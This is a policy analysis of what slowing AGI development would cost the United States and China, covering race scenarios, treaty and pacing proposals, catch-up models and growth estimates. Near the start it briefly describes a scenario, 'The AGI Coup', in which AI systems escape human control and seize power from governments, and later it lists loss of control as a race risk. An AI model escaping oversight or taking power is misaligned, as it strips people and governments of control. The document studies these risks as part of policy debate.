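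| Result | Several developers in a close race | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The scenario closest to Aschenbrenner's picture of American dominance is "The New '90s", in which other countries build AGI more than a year after the United States and are years behind in using it. Today's lead is shorter. In "Cold War 2", China and the United States develop roughly equal AGI, which the study classes as a gain for China because the United States loses its clear military edge. A single leader doesn't guarantee a national victory, since in "The AGI Coup" the systems of a few dominant companies escape human control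 and take power from every government.

In the scenario "The Corked Bottle", an AI accident frightens governments into signing a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets inspectors monitor data centers. Inspection is patchy, and the United States and China both continue in secret, though more slowly than before. Each watches the other for unexplained scientific breakthroughs or sudden growth. Neither gains a decisive lead, but they remain rivals, and either might race ahead at any time. The scenario suggests that a slowdown with weak inspection could reduce the danger from AI itself while doing little to reassure either military.

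### When fear of being overtaken becomes a danger

"Mushroom Cloud Computing" describes a scenario in which war stops AGI development. China sees the American lead growing, fears that it will fall behind for good, and threatens force to gain control of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The paper compares China to Japan in 1941, which attacked Pearl Harbor partly because it expected its position to get worse. This could happen even if China's leaders are wrong to believe that the American lead in AGI will be decisive.

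SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a paper that separates gradual gains from abrupt ones. A country that expects to fall somewhat behind has little reason to start a war, but one that expects permanent inferiority might attack while it still can. In simplified form, an attack looks worthwhile if:

p × q × D > W

Here p is the chance that the rival's lead will become decisive, q is the chance that an attack would prevent it, D is the loss from being dominated, and W is the loss from fighting the war. If D is 100, W is 40 and an attack has an even chance of working, the attacker must be more than 80 percent sure that the lead will be decisive. If the rival has nuclear weapons and W is 90, p × q has to exceed 0.9, so the attacker would have to be almost certain of both. If the gains are gradual, D might be only 10, and an attack would not make sense at either value of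 W.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons why p and q may stay low. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and bombing a nuclear power's data centers would be extremely dangerous. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. The other two risks in their title are losing the race and losing control of the AI.

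AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments could look at the same evidence and both conclude that they would win a war, or both fear that they would soon lose their deterrent. Pimpale expects such fears to affect policy long before anyone can carry out a disarming strike. A worried state might build more warheads or prepare to launch on the first warning of an attack, which would leave less time to recognize a false alarm.

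*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government after a supposed AGI breakthrough. Those who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes preparing to withstand a rival's AI-enabled forces instead of trying to win the race or restrict its pace. A country that could withstand a rival's lead would have a smaller D in the formula, and so less reason to attack.

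Experts disagree about whether a slowdown would calm these fears. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replies in another chapter that speed itself causes accidents because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument is strongest against a slowdown that leaves each side guessing what the other is doing in secret. It is much weaker if each side can inspect the other's data centers, because inspection would reduce the uncertainty that worries her.

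## Specifying the slowdown: who is bound, what stops and for how long

How much a country would lose by slowing AGI development depends on what governments restrict. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter doesn't specify what to limit or for how long. Proposals that do range from a two-week wait inside one company to a worldwide halt that could last decades, so no single figure can describe what the United States or China would lose from a slowdown.

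The proposals differ in which countries they cover, what they limit (training, research, deployment or data centers), how long they last, whether the compute supply can keep growing in the meantime, and how they end. Deployment here includes a company's own use of its models, for example to build the next ones, as well as sales to customers.

### A worldwide halt on large training runs

The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use, measured in FLOP. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for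 runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and allow smaller runs without permission.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. But a limit on compute alone would not keep models less capable than DeepSeek-R1 for long. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, developers could match it with a quarter of the compute, and so within the limit, 16 months after its release. That date has already passed. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

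A halt to AGI development would have to cover every country to work. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would lead a coalition and could sanction states that refused to join. The halt would last until somebody could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

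People could keep using existing models, so they would lose nothing on the first day. The laboratories would be harmed first, because they could not train successors to their best models, and their shareholders would be harmed almost immediately afterwards. The ban would also partly protect the laboratories, because a new competitor could not legally train a model as large as theirs.

The draft also acknowledges that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead in AI, burdening industry and financial markets, forgoing useful capabilities and risking the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors. American companies would still own the strongest existing models, but they could no longer build better ones to stay ahead.

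Chip makers would lose orders for large training clusters but could still sell chips for running existing models in monitored data centers. The value of that business is hard to estimate. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that 20 years of using today's AI would change the world about as much as the internet did. A columnist at Semafor also expects years of growth from current models, but only if companies build more data centers. If they are right, a halt that allowed compute to grow would cost most countries much less than one that also froze data centers.

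### A ceiling that the United States and China raise together

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Kokotajlo, recommends a different deal, called Plan A. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a scenario of what governments should do, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

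The scenario includes two halts. In the first, both countries declare their chips and suspend new training runs while they negotiate rules and install monitoring equipment. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, training speeds up again in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise together and by the same amount. The second halt comes around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in nearly every profession. The governments then use many of these systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Progress resumes around 2040, although Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if the problem remained unsolved. The authors aim for roughly a decade partly because they doubt a deal would hold much longer.

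Plan A lets compute grow throughout. In the scenario, the world economy grows by about 85 percent in 2032–33, and governments then limit growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and robots with tradable permits. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs, and the state supports the rest with a dividend. These figures assume explosive growth, whereas most economists forecast ordinary gains.

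A ceiling on capability does little harm until AI would otherwise have exceeded it. If AI improved as slowly as most economists expect, Plan A's later pause might never take effect, and most of the harm would come from the initial halt, the inspections and the loss of commercial secrets. The MIRI treaty, by contrast, would restrict training from the start, however slowly AI was improving. Plan A would reduce growth most if AI would otherwise advance as fast as the plan predicts.

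The leading laboratories would also be the first to lose out under Plan A, but for a different reason. They would have to publish their research, or as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look* (2026), "everything but the model weights", which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Dozens of companies around the world could then catch up. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, an unofficial guide, quotes Plan A as predicting strong opposition from the leading companies. The United States would also lose part of its strategic position, since its lead depends heavily on those companies' secrets.

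Chip makers would do much better under Plan A than under the MIRI treaty, because data centers would keep multiplying. But the owners of those data centers would risk having them seized or destroyed. Kokotajlo worries that if the deal collapsed after years of construction, countries would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Plan A therefore requires that countries be able to destroy any data centers built since the deal. In the scenario, China puts its new data centers in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival could seize or destroy them without starting a world war.

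In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one contributor preferred the opposite approach, letting algorithms improve but heavily restricting the supply of compute. They thought this might gain 15 to 30 years by itself. It would leave much less compute available if the race resumed, but chip makers would bear far more of the cost.

### Rules for American laboratories

Amodei's November 2026 proposals start with American companies, which would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing, and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposed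 wait as perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially.

A company could still sell the new model to customers during the waiting period, so users would hardly notice the wait and most revenue would continue. The company's research would slow down, by an amount that depends on how much the newest model helps researchers. That is one of the least certain numbers in the debate.

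Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also paused model launches. Pausing launches costs it revenue from models it has already paid to build, and investors who bought shares when it went public in November bear part of the loss.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes several stronger options. One would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research. A company that now uses half its compute to improve its models would have to cut that share to 5 percent. It could still earn money from the compute that serves customers, who might get more capacity than before. Raising the customers' share to 100 percent would amount to a pause.

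Another option would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This works like Amodei's waiting period but lasts much longer. It would hold companies back little if AI isn't speeding up research very much, so people who doubt that AI will soon automate its own development have less reason to oppose it. A further option would cap risk instead of speed, for example at a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Nobody can estimate the economic cost of that rule in advance, because it would depend on what the assessors concluded about each company.

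By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, but none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act would all let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let it limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

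### Policies that slow only one country

American export controls on chips and overseas computing power already slow Chinese AI without restricting any American laboratory. They hurt Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot AI first, but American chip makers also lose sales. The controls have no built-in end date, so the total harm depends on how soon China can make good substitutes.

Amodei wants to combine chip controls with slower development in the United States. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names three chip-control bills that Amodei supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei's full program would therefore slow both countries, the United States through rules for its laboratories and China through a shortage of chips. An estimate that counted only the laboratory rules would probably overstate how much ground the United States would lose.

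Local limits on data centers could slow AGI development slightly if they made compute scarcer across the country. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Most of the voters' complaints were about electricity bills, water and pollution, so few of them were trying to slow AGI.

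Developers would be hurt first, by losing sites or moving to places with weaker rules. If enough places refused data centers, laboratories would have to divide a smaller supply of compute between customers and training. A company afraid of falling behind might protect its training runs and raise prices for customers. The restrictions could then hurt users more than they slowed frontier development, which is the opposite of what the AI Futures Project intends by reserving compute for customers. Companies could also build abroad, which would help other countries that host data centers.

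The table compares these policies on the five points and lists who would bear the losses first. The duration column also gives the condition for ending each policy.

| Policy | Covers | Limits | Lasts | Can compute grow? | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Every country | Large training runs and some research | Possibly decades, until superintelligence is safe to build | Yes, under monitoring | Laboratories and shareholders |
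| Plan A | The United States and China, then others | Capability | 2029 to about 2040, or until AI is safe enough | Yes, up to a cap | Leading laboratories, and the US lead |
| Amodei's waiting period | US companies | Use of a new model to build the next | 60 to 90 days for each much stronger model | Yes | Laboratories |
| Minimum compute shares | US companies | Compute for improving models | Until an international deal replaces them or China gets too close | Yes | Laboratories |
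| US chip controls | Mainly China | Chips and access to them | No fixed end | Less in China | Chinese laboratories and US chip makers |
| Local data center limits | Parts of the United States | Construction | Varies by place | Less in those places | Developers, then perhaps users |

### Why six weeks of delay may amount to days

Delaying a training run doesn't delay capability by the same amount, so even a precise number of weeks can be misleading. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In the AI Futures Project's model, the median resulting delay in dangerous capabilities is only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

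Much of the difference arises because research continues while the training run waits. At the rate of algorithmic progress used above, six weeks of research cuts the compute a run needs by about 11 percent. A run that would have taken 100 days could then reach the same level in about 89, recovering 11 of the 42 lost days. Researchers can also keep improving the models they already have and using them for research. The calculation is rough, but together these effects could make the final delay much shorter than six weeks.

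Amodei nonetheless calls the postponement "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, because a six-week delay could make Anthropic lose its place among its American rivals and some revenue, yet barely change when the United States as a whole reaches a given level of AI. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. Losing their work on capabilities could slow its models more than starting one run late.

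A wait before internal use has a larger effect because it keeps the best model out of research. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait for every improved model from January 2027 would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies again to each stronger model. It isn't much longer because researchers can keep using the last approved model, which is only slightly worse.

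These results aren't independent, since both come from the AI Futures Project's model. They also depend on how quickly AI would advance without the rule. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect fully automated AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, much sooner than they expected a few months earlier. If that forecast is roughly right, the proposed wait would be much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

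In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) argues against extending the rule to training to lengthen the delay, because developers would accumulate better algorithms during the wait and could use them as soon as it ended. Developers would also have a reason to submit fewer versions of a model for testing, since each submission would delay their work.

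A country's loss depends on how long the slowdown delays AI capability. In the earlier example of ordinary growth, a one-year delay in model progress cost 0.3 percent of output, so a 126-day delay would cost about 0.1 percent and a three-day delay almost nothing. If AI would otherwise have made the economy grow by 15 percent a year instead of 2, the 126-day delay would cost about 4 percent of output and the three-day delay about 0.1 percent.

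## Estimating what a country loses by slowing alone

A country that slows AI development alone loses output and also gives its rival a delay it can use to catch up. American opponents of a slowdown often make this objection. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had been posting about winning the AI race. Some people who want to slow down also take this danger seriously. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the argument was "absolutely correct". He suggested using export controls to build a lead and then using part of it for safety, perhaps six months of a two-year lead.

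Prasad and Welch made a fuller case in *AI Race*, in reply to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. They think AI is more like the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War than a race in which a runner can fall behind for a while and still win. The naval race had no finish line, so each side had to worry about being behind at any moment.

The strength of the objection depends on how much of its lead a country would lose by slowing, and whether it would regain that lead afterward.

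### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader, which has the most capable AI, and a follower close behind it. The follower advances through its own research and through knowledge spillover, the passage of research ideas and methods from the leader:

follower's progress per month = a × e^(γt) × r + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's, on a scale where 0 is AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The terms before the plus sign are the follower's own research. This research starts at speed a, and e^(γt) is how much the follower's research capacity has grown after t months, which Gan sets to double every year. The factor r is how much the follower's AI helps its researchers, and it rises tenfold as F_B goes from 0 to 1. The last term is spillover,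 or what the follower copies from the leader, which closes a share δ of the gap each month and stops when the follower catches up.

In a simpler example, the follower's own research stays constant. Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead and both countries gain 10 points a month, so the follower is six months behind. Of the follower's 10 points, 2 come from its own research and 8 from spillover. If the leader halts, the spillover shrinks as the gap closes.

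| Months after the halt | Gap | Monthly gain from spillover | Monthly gain from own research | Total monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 35 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 19 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. If it had earned all 10 points itself, it would have needed only six. Gan's formula for this simpler case is:

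catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here u is spillover divided by own research when the leader stops, which is 8 / 2 = 4. δ is 8 / 60, or about 0.13.

Spillover also lets the leader recover most of the lead it loses in a halt. In the example, the gap is 35 points after a three-month halt. If the leader then resumes at 10 points a month, the follower can't keep up at first, because a smaller gap gives it less to copy. The gap widens to about 49 points after six months and 55 after a year. If the follower made all its progress on its own, the same halt would permanently cut the gap to 30 points. In both cases, the leader reaches every later level of AI three months late.

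A leader that slows down without stopping can keep some lead indefinitely, as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader in the example slowed to 5 points a month, the gap would settle at 22.5 points, leaving room for a later halt of about seven months instead of 12. If it slowed to 1 point a month, the follower would overtake it in about 16 months.

### How the result depends on assumptions

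Gan's full model assumes that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then calculated that they are consistent if the follower gets 81 percent of its early progress from spillover. With constant research speeds, a 12-month catch-up time would imply a spillover share of 94 percent if the lag were four months and 58 percent if it were eight. The 81 percent is therefore not evidence of how much of its progress China actually gets from the United States.

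Gan also tries followers that do more of their own research but are still six months behind.

| Follower's research capacity, as a share of the leader's | Early progress from spillover | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 months |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 months |

The follower in the last row has as much compute as the leader and catches up in less than six months, because the leader made the same progress earlier, with less compute.

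The first row probably describes a weaker rival than China. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so a follower with 13 percent of the leader's research capacity has only 1.7 percent of its compute. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Under Gan's assumption, China would then have a third of the US research capacity and would catch up in eight or nine months. This assumes that both countries use the same share of their compute for research and use it equally well.

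In Gan's main case, a leader that normally spends half its compute on improving AI could cut that share to 0.86 percent without ever losing its lead. If its rival had a ninth of its compute, the minimum would be about 5.6 percent. The strict domestic rule that the AI Futures Project describes would leave American companies 5 percent, just under that minimum, so China could eventually draw level if it kept racing.

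### Why a rule that makes one country safer could raise the global risk

Slowing alone can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Gan estimates the chance that a leading country or its follower causes a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI, before either country's AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader's own program has a 75 percent chance of causing one. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers this to 65 percent, and a rule that researchers use only older models lowers it to 68 percent. But if the follower keeps racing, both rules raise the chance that one country or the other causes a catastrophe.

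| Leader's policy while the follower races | Global chance of catastrophe | Part that comes from the follower | Global chance if the slower country's program stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Older models for research | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability, 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |

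The ceiling and the older-model rule slow development mostly in its late stages, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then has time to catch up, and for some months two countries have dangerous systems instead of one. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole period. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to late rules for a different reason, comparing them to waiting until the edge of a cliff to brake, when the brakes may work less well than expected.

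These percentages rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75 percent is another judgment from the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader and never slows down. The first two columns of percentages also assume that once one country finishes, the other's AI stops being dangerous, perhaps because the winner intervenes. The last column drops that assumption, and the finding largely disappears, since the ceiling makes no difference and the older-model rule slightly reduces the risk. Whether domestic rules backfire therefore depends on whether the winner can make its rival's AI safe, which nobody knows.

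China might not race as hard as the model assumes. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers want AI to strengthen many industries and services and are not aiming for AGI. A government with that goal would have less reason to exploit an American pause. But China's government might change its mind if it saw a chance to lead, and individual Chinese companies may already be more ambitious than it is.

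### How far behind China is

Most estimates put China six to eight months behind the United States. Epoch AI finds an average gap of seven months since 2023. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested six months in January, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. In a July interview, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations put the gap at six to eight months (Froman and McGuire, 2026, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*).

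Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to contradict them. It concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). But a small difference in scores can still take months to close, and a test that most good models do well on can't show much difference between them.

The July release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of test matters. Some analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap with US models to weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

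A week later, the British and American governments published tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability. K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One of the benchmarks in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. McGuire interprets the assessment as showing that K3 is about six months behind the American models. The scores can differ this much with a gap of only six months because American models had improved so quickly at hacking.

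China has gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). The trend since 2023 is less clear, as the gap has fluctuated without closing and may have widened this autumn. The six months in Amodei's 2025 suggestion would be a quarter of a two-year lead, but most of a lead of about seven months.

### How much China relies on American technology

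The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. There is good evidence that these companies learn from American models. All three leading American laboratories and the White House have accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, though the accusers have a commercial or political interest in the claim. McGuire says that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. K3 could have picked up the name from text on the internet, but that doesn't as easily explain why its writing closely resembles Fable's. McGuire adds that distillation replaces only part of the training process.

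China also relies on American chips. The White House said Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. McGuire thinks China's reliance on American technology is growing.

But these two kinds of reliance affect a country that slows alone in opposite ways. If American laboratories stopped improving their models, Chinese companies would run out of new answers to copy, but their American chips would keep working. In Gan's equation, chips contribute to the follower's own research, which doesn't slow as the gap closes. China could therefore depend heavily on American technology and still catch up quickly.

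Chip controls and better laboratory security could both give the leader more time. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, cutting either the follower's own research or its spillover by a tenth adds about 0.6 months. In Gan's full model, halving spillover extends the longest safe pause from 12 months to 15.2, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends it to 13.5.

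No public study measures how much Chinese progress would continue if the American frontier stopped advancing, so for now any estimate of catch-up time has to be a range. For a lead of six or seven months, Gan's cases suggest roughly half a year to a year, as long as China has less compute than the United States.

### Modest rules and full pauses

Most safety rules would use up very little of that time. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, late 2025), Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the main American proposals, which would require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons. He guessed that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, a tenth of a percent of the $25 billion or more needed to train a future model.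 People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total closer to 1 percent.

Alexander allowed another 1 percent for the next round of rules, which he expected to cover outside audits and tracking the location of chips. If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's without the rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large under both rounds of rules. He equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, so the rules would shorten the American lead by three to six days.

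Chip policy affects the balance far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If advanced chips could be sold to China, the United States would add only about twice as much. Some safety rules might even widen the American lead. California's law requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder.

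But the rules may become more expensive and more numerous. Alexander considers a case in which there are eventually ten rules, each adding 10 percent to the cost of training instead of 1 percent. Together they would multiply that cost by about 2.6 and reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to less than fourfold, which could decide a close race.

The later proposals from Amodei and members of Congress are much stricter than the rules Alexander considered. This doesn't show that the earlier rules led to the later proposals, and Amodei attributes his change of mind partly to how fast AI has advanced since the summer. But we can infer little about the rules under discussion now from a reassuring estimate for the 2025 rules.

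The newer rules also add more delay than expense. A 60-day wait before using each new model for research would barely affect a company's training budget, but Gould and Bostock estimated that it would delay superintelligence by about four months. If China kept its own pace, that delay would erase more than half of a seven-month lead. If China depended on spillover, the loss would be smaller, and some of the lead would return.

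Parrack thinks the United States can still pace itself, because its advantage in compute, which lets it run more AI researchers and workers, matters more than a few months of research. Parrack also considers what could go wrong, including failed export controls, an accidental loss of the lead, and a decision by China to pool its compute. If four American companies split the country's compute equally and China combined all of its own, each company would have only 2.25 times as much as China instead of nine times as much.

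Even a ninefold advantage is unlikely to be enough for a pause of many years. Lifland thinks a pause that long would be needed to make the risks very small, and that the American lead is nowhere near large enough to allow it. He still wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, but as a way to open negotiations. If China refused a deal, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing.

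### What a leader might gain by holding back

Lifland's plan assumes that a pause would show China that the United States is serious. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines when such signals work. They use "restraint" to mean a commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which a country could make without slowing down. Much of their analysis still applies to a promised slowdown, because a rival would have many of the same reasons to doubt it.

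The main benefit they see is a lower risk of preventive war. In the earlier example, a rival would attack if it was more than 80 percent sure that the leader's advantage would become decisive. Suppose the rival came to believe there was a 30 percent chance that the leader would not use such an advantage against it. Its expected loss if the leader gained a decisive advantage would fall from 100 to 70. An attack with an even chance of working would then save it at most 35 on average, less than the 40 it would lose from war, so it would not attack even if it were certain that the advantage would become decisive. Patell and Guest similarly conclude that a leader may not need to convince its rivals completely, since the rivals are already unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible.

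A signal is believable only if an aggressive government would be unwilling to send it. Private assurances are not believable because they require no sacrifice. Spending money up front doesn't work either, since a government that planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more from avoiding an attack and would willingly pay. Public promises put a country's reputation at risk, but a country with overwhelming power might stop caring about its reputation. Its leaders might also change their minds, or lose office to people who never made the promise.

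The leader's promise is more convincing if breaking it would mean forfeiting a deposit. Much as under Plan A, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The right size for the deposit is hard to judge, because an amount that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country with much more powerful AI. That country might also be able to take its chips back by force. The strongest guarantee would be to build only AI that could not or would not help to attack others, but rivals would need to verify that this was true of every system they knew about and that there were no secret ones.

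By these standards, a pause that Washington could end whenever it liked would be weak evidence of its intentions. It might also create a new danger. Prasad and Welch worry that if China briefly caught up and expected to fall behind again, its leaders might feel they had to act against Taiwan before they lost the chance. A short halt followed by a rapid restart fits that scenario better than a slower but steady pace. The danger is probably smaller than they suggest, because a few months of model progress adds little to military strength outside cyber operations.

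Tighter chip controls might protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they also make it harder to persuade Beijing that the slowdown is an act of restraint. Amodei's September essay called for both, and China's commerce ministry dismissed the essay as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

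## Working out who loses ground when both leaders slow

If the United States and China both slow AI development, both will be poorer than they would have been. Whether either loses ground to the other depends on how much of each country's growth relies on better AI models and how much of that growth the slowdown removes. A short formula combines these two quantities.

### A test based on growth rates

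Suppose a country's output grows at a rate of a + b per year, where a is the growth that needs better models and b is all other growth, including growth from adopting existing models. If a slowdown removes a fraction s of a, the growth rate falls by s × a. After T years, the logarithm of the country's output is lower by T × s × a than it would have been without the slowdown.

The logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms, so subtracting China's loss from America's gives the effect on relative output:

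change in log(US output / Chinese output) = −T × (s_US × a_US − s_CN × a_CN)

A result of −0.01 means the ratio falls by about 1 percent. For larger falls, the percentage is somewhat smaller than the change in the logarithm, so −0.20 means a fall of 18 percent.

Other growth, b, cancels out. If it is 2 points a year faster in China than in the United States, the ratio will fall by almost 10 percent in five years, with or without a slowdown. The slowdown's effect on the ratio depends only on the difference between s_US × a_US and s_CN × a_CN. A country that depends heavily on better models can still gain ground if its rival, though less dependent on them, loses a large enough fraction of its gain. The slowdown leaves the ratio unchanged when s_CN / s_US equals a_US / a_CN.

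### Four cases over five years

Economists rarely estimate *a* separately, so the inputs in the table are illustrative. They are based on the assumption that better models add more to growth in the United States, where a larger share of work takes place in offices. The values of *a* are in percentage points of growth a year.

| Case | a_US | a_CN | s_US | s_CN | US output | Chinese output | US-China ratio |
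|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow by half | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5% | −1.5% | −1.0% |
| Only the United States slows | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | −2.5% | 0 | −2.5% |
| Both slow by half during explosive growth | 20 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −39% | −26% | −18% |
| Both slow, and China can no longer copy US advances | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −2.5% | −2.7% | +0.2% |

With ordinary growth, the relative effects are small. At market exchange rates, American output was about 1.53 times China's in 2024. That ratio would fall to about 1.51 if both countries slowed by half, and to about 1.49 if only the United States did. The dollar-yuan exchange rate can move that much in a few months. The true effects could be smaller, because these estimates assume that better models alone add 1.0 percentage point a year to American growth, which is more than most economists expect from AI as a whole. On Beckley's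 index, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head, the percentage changes would be roughly twice as large.

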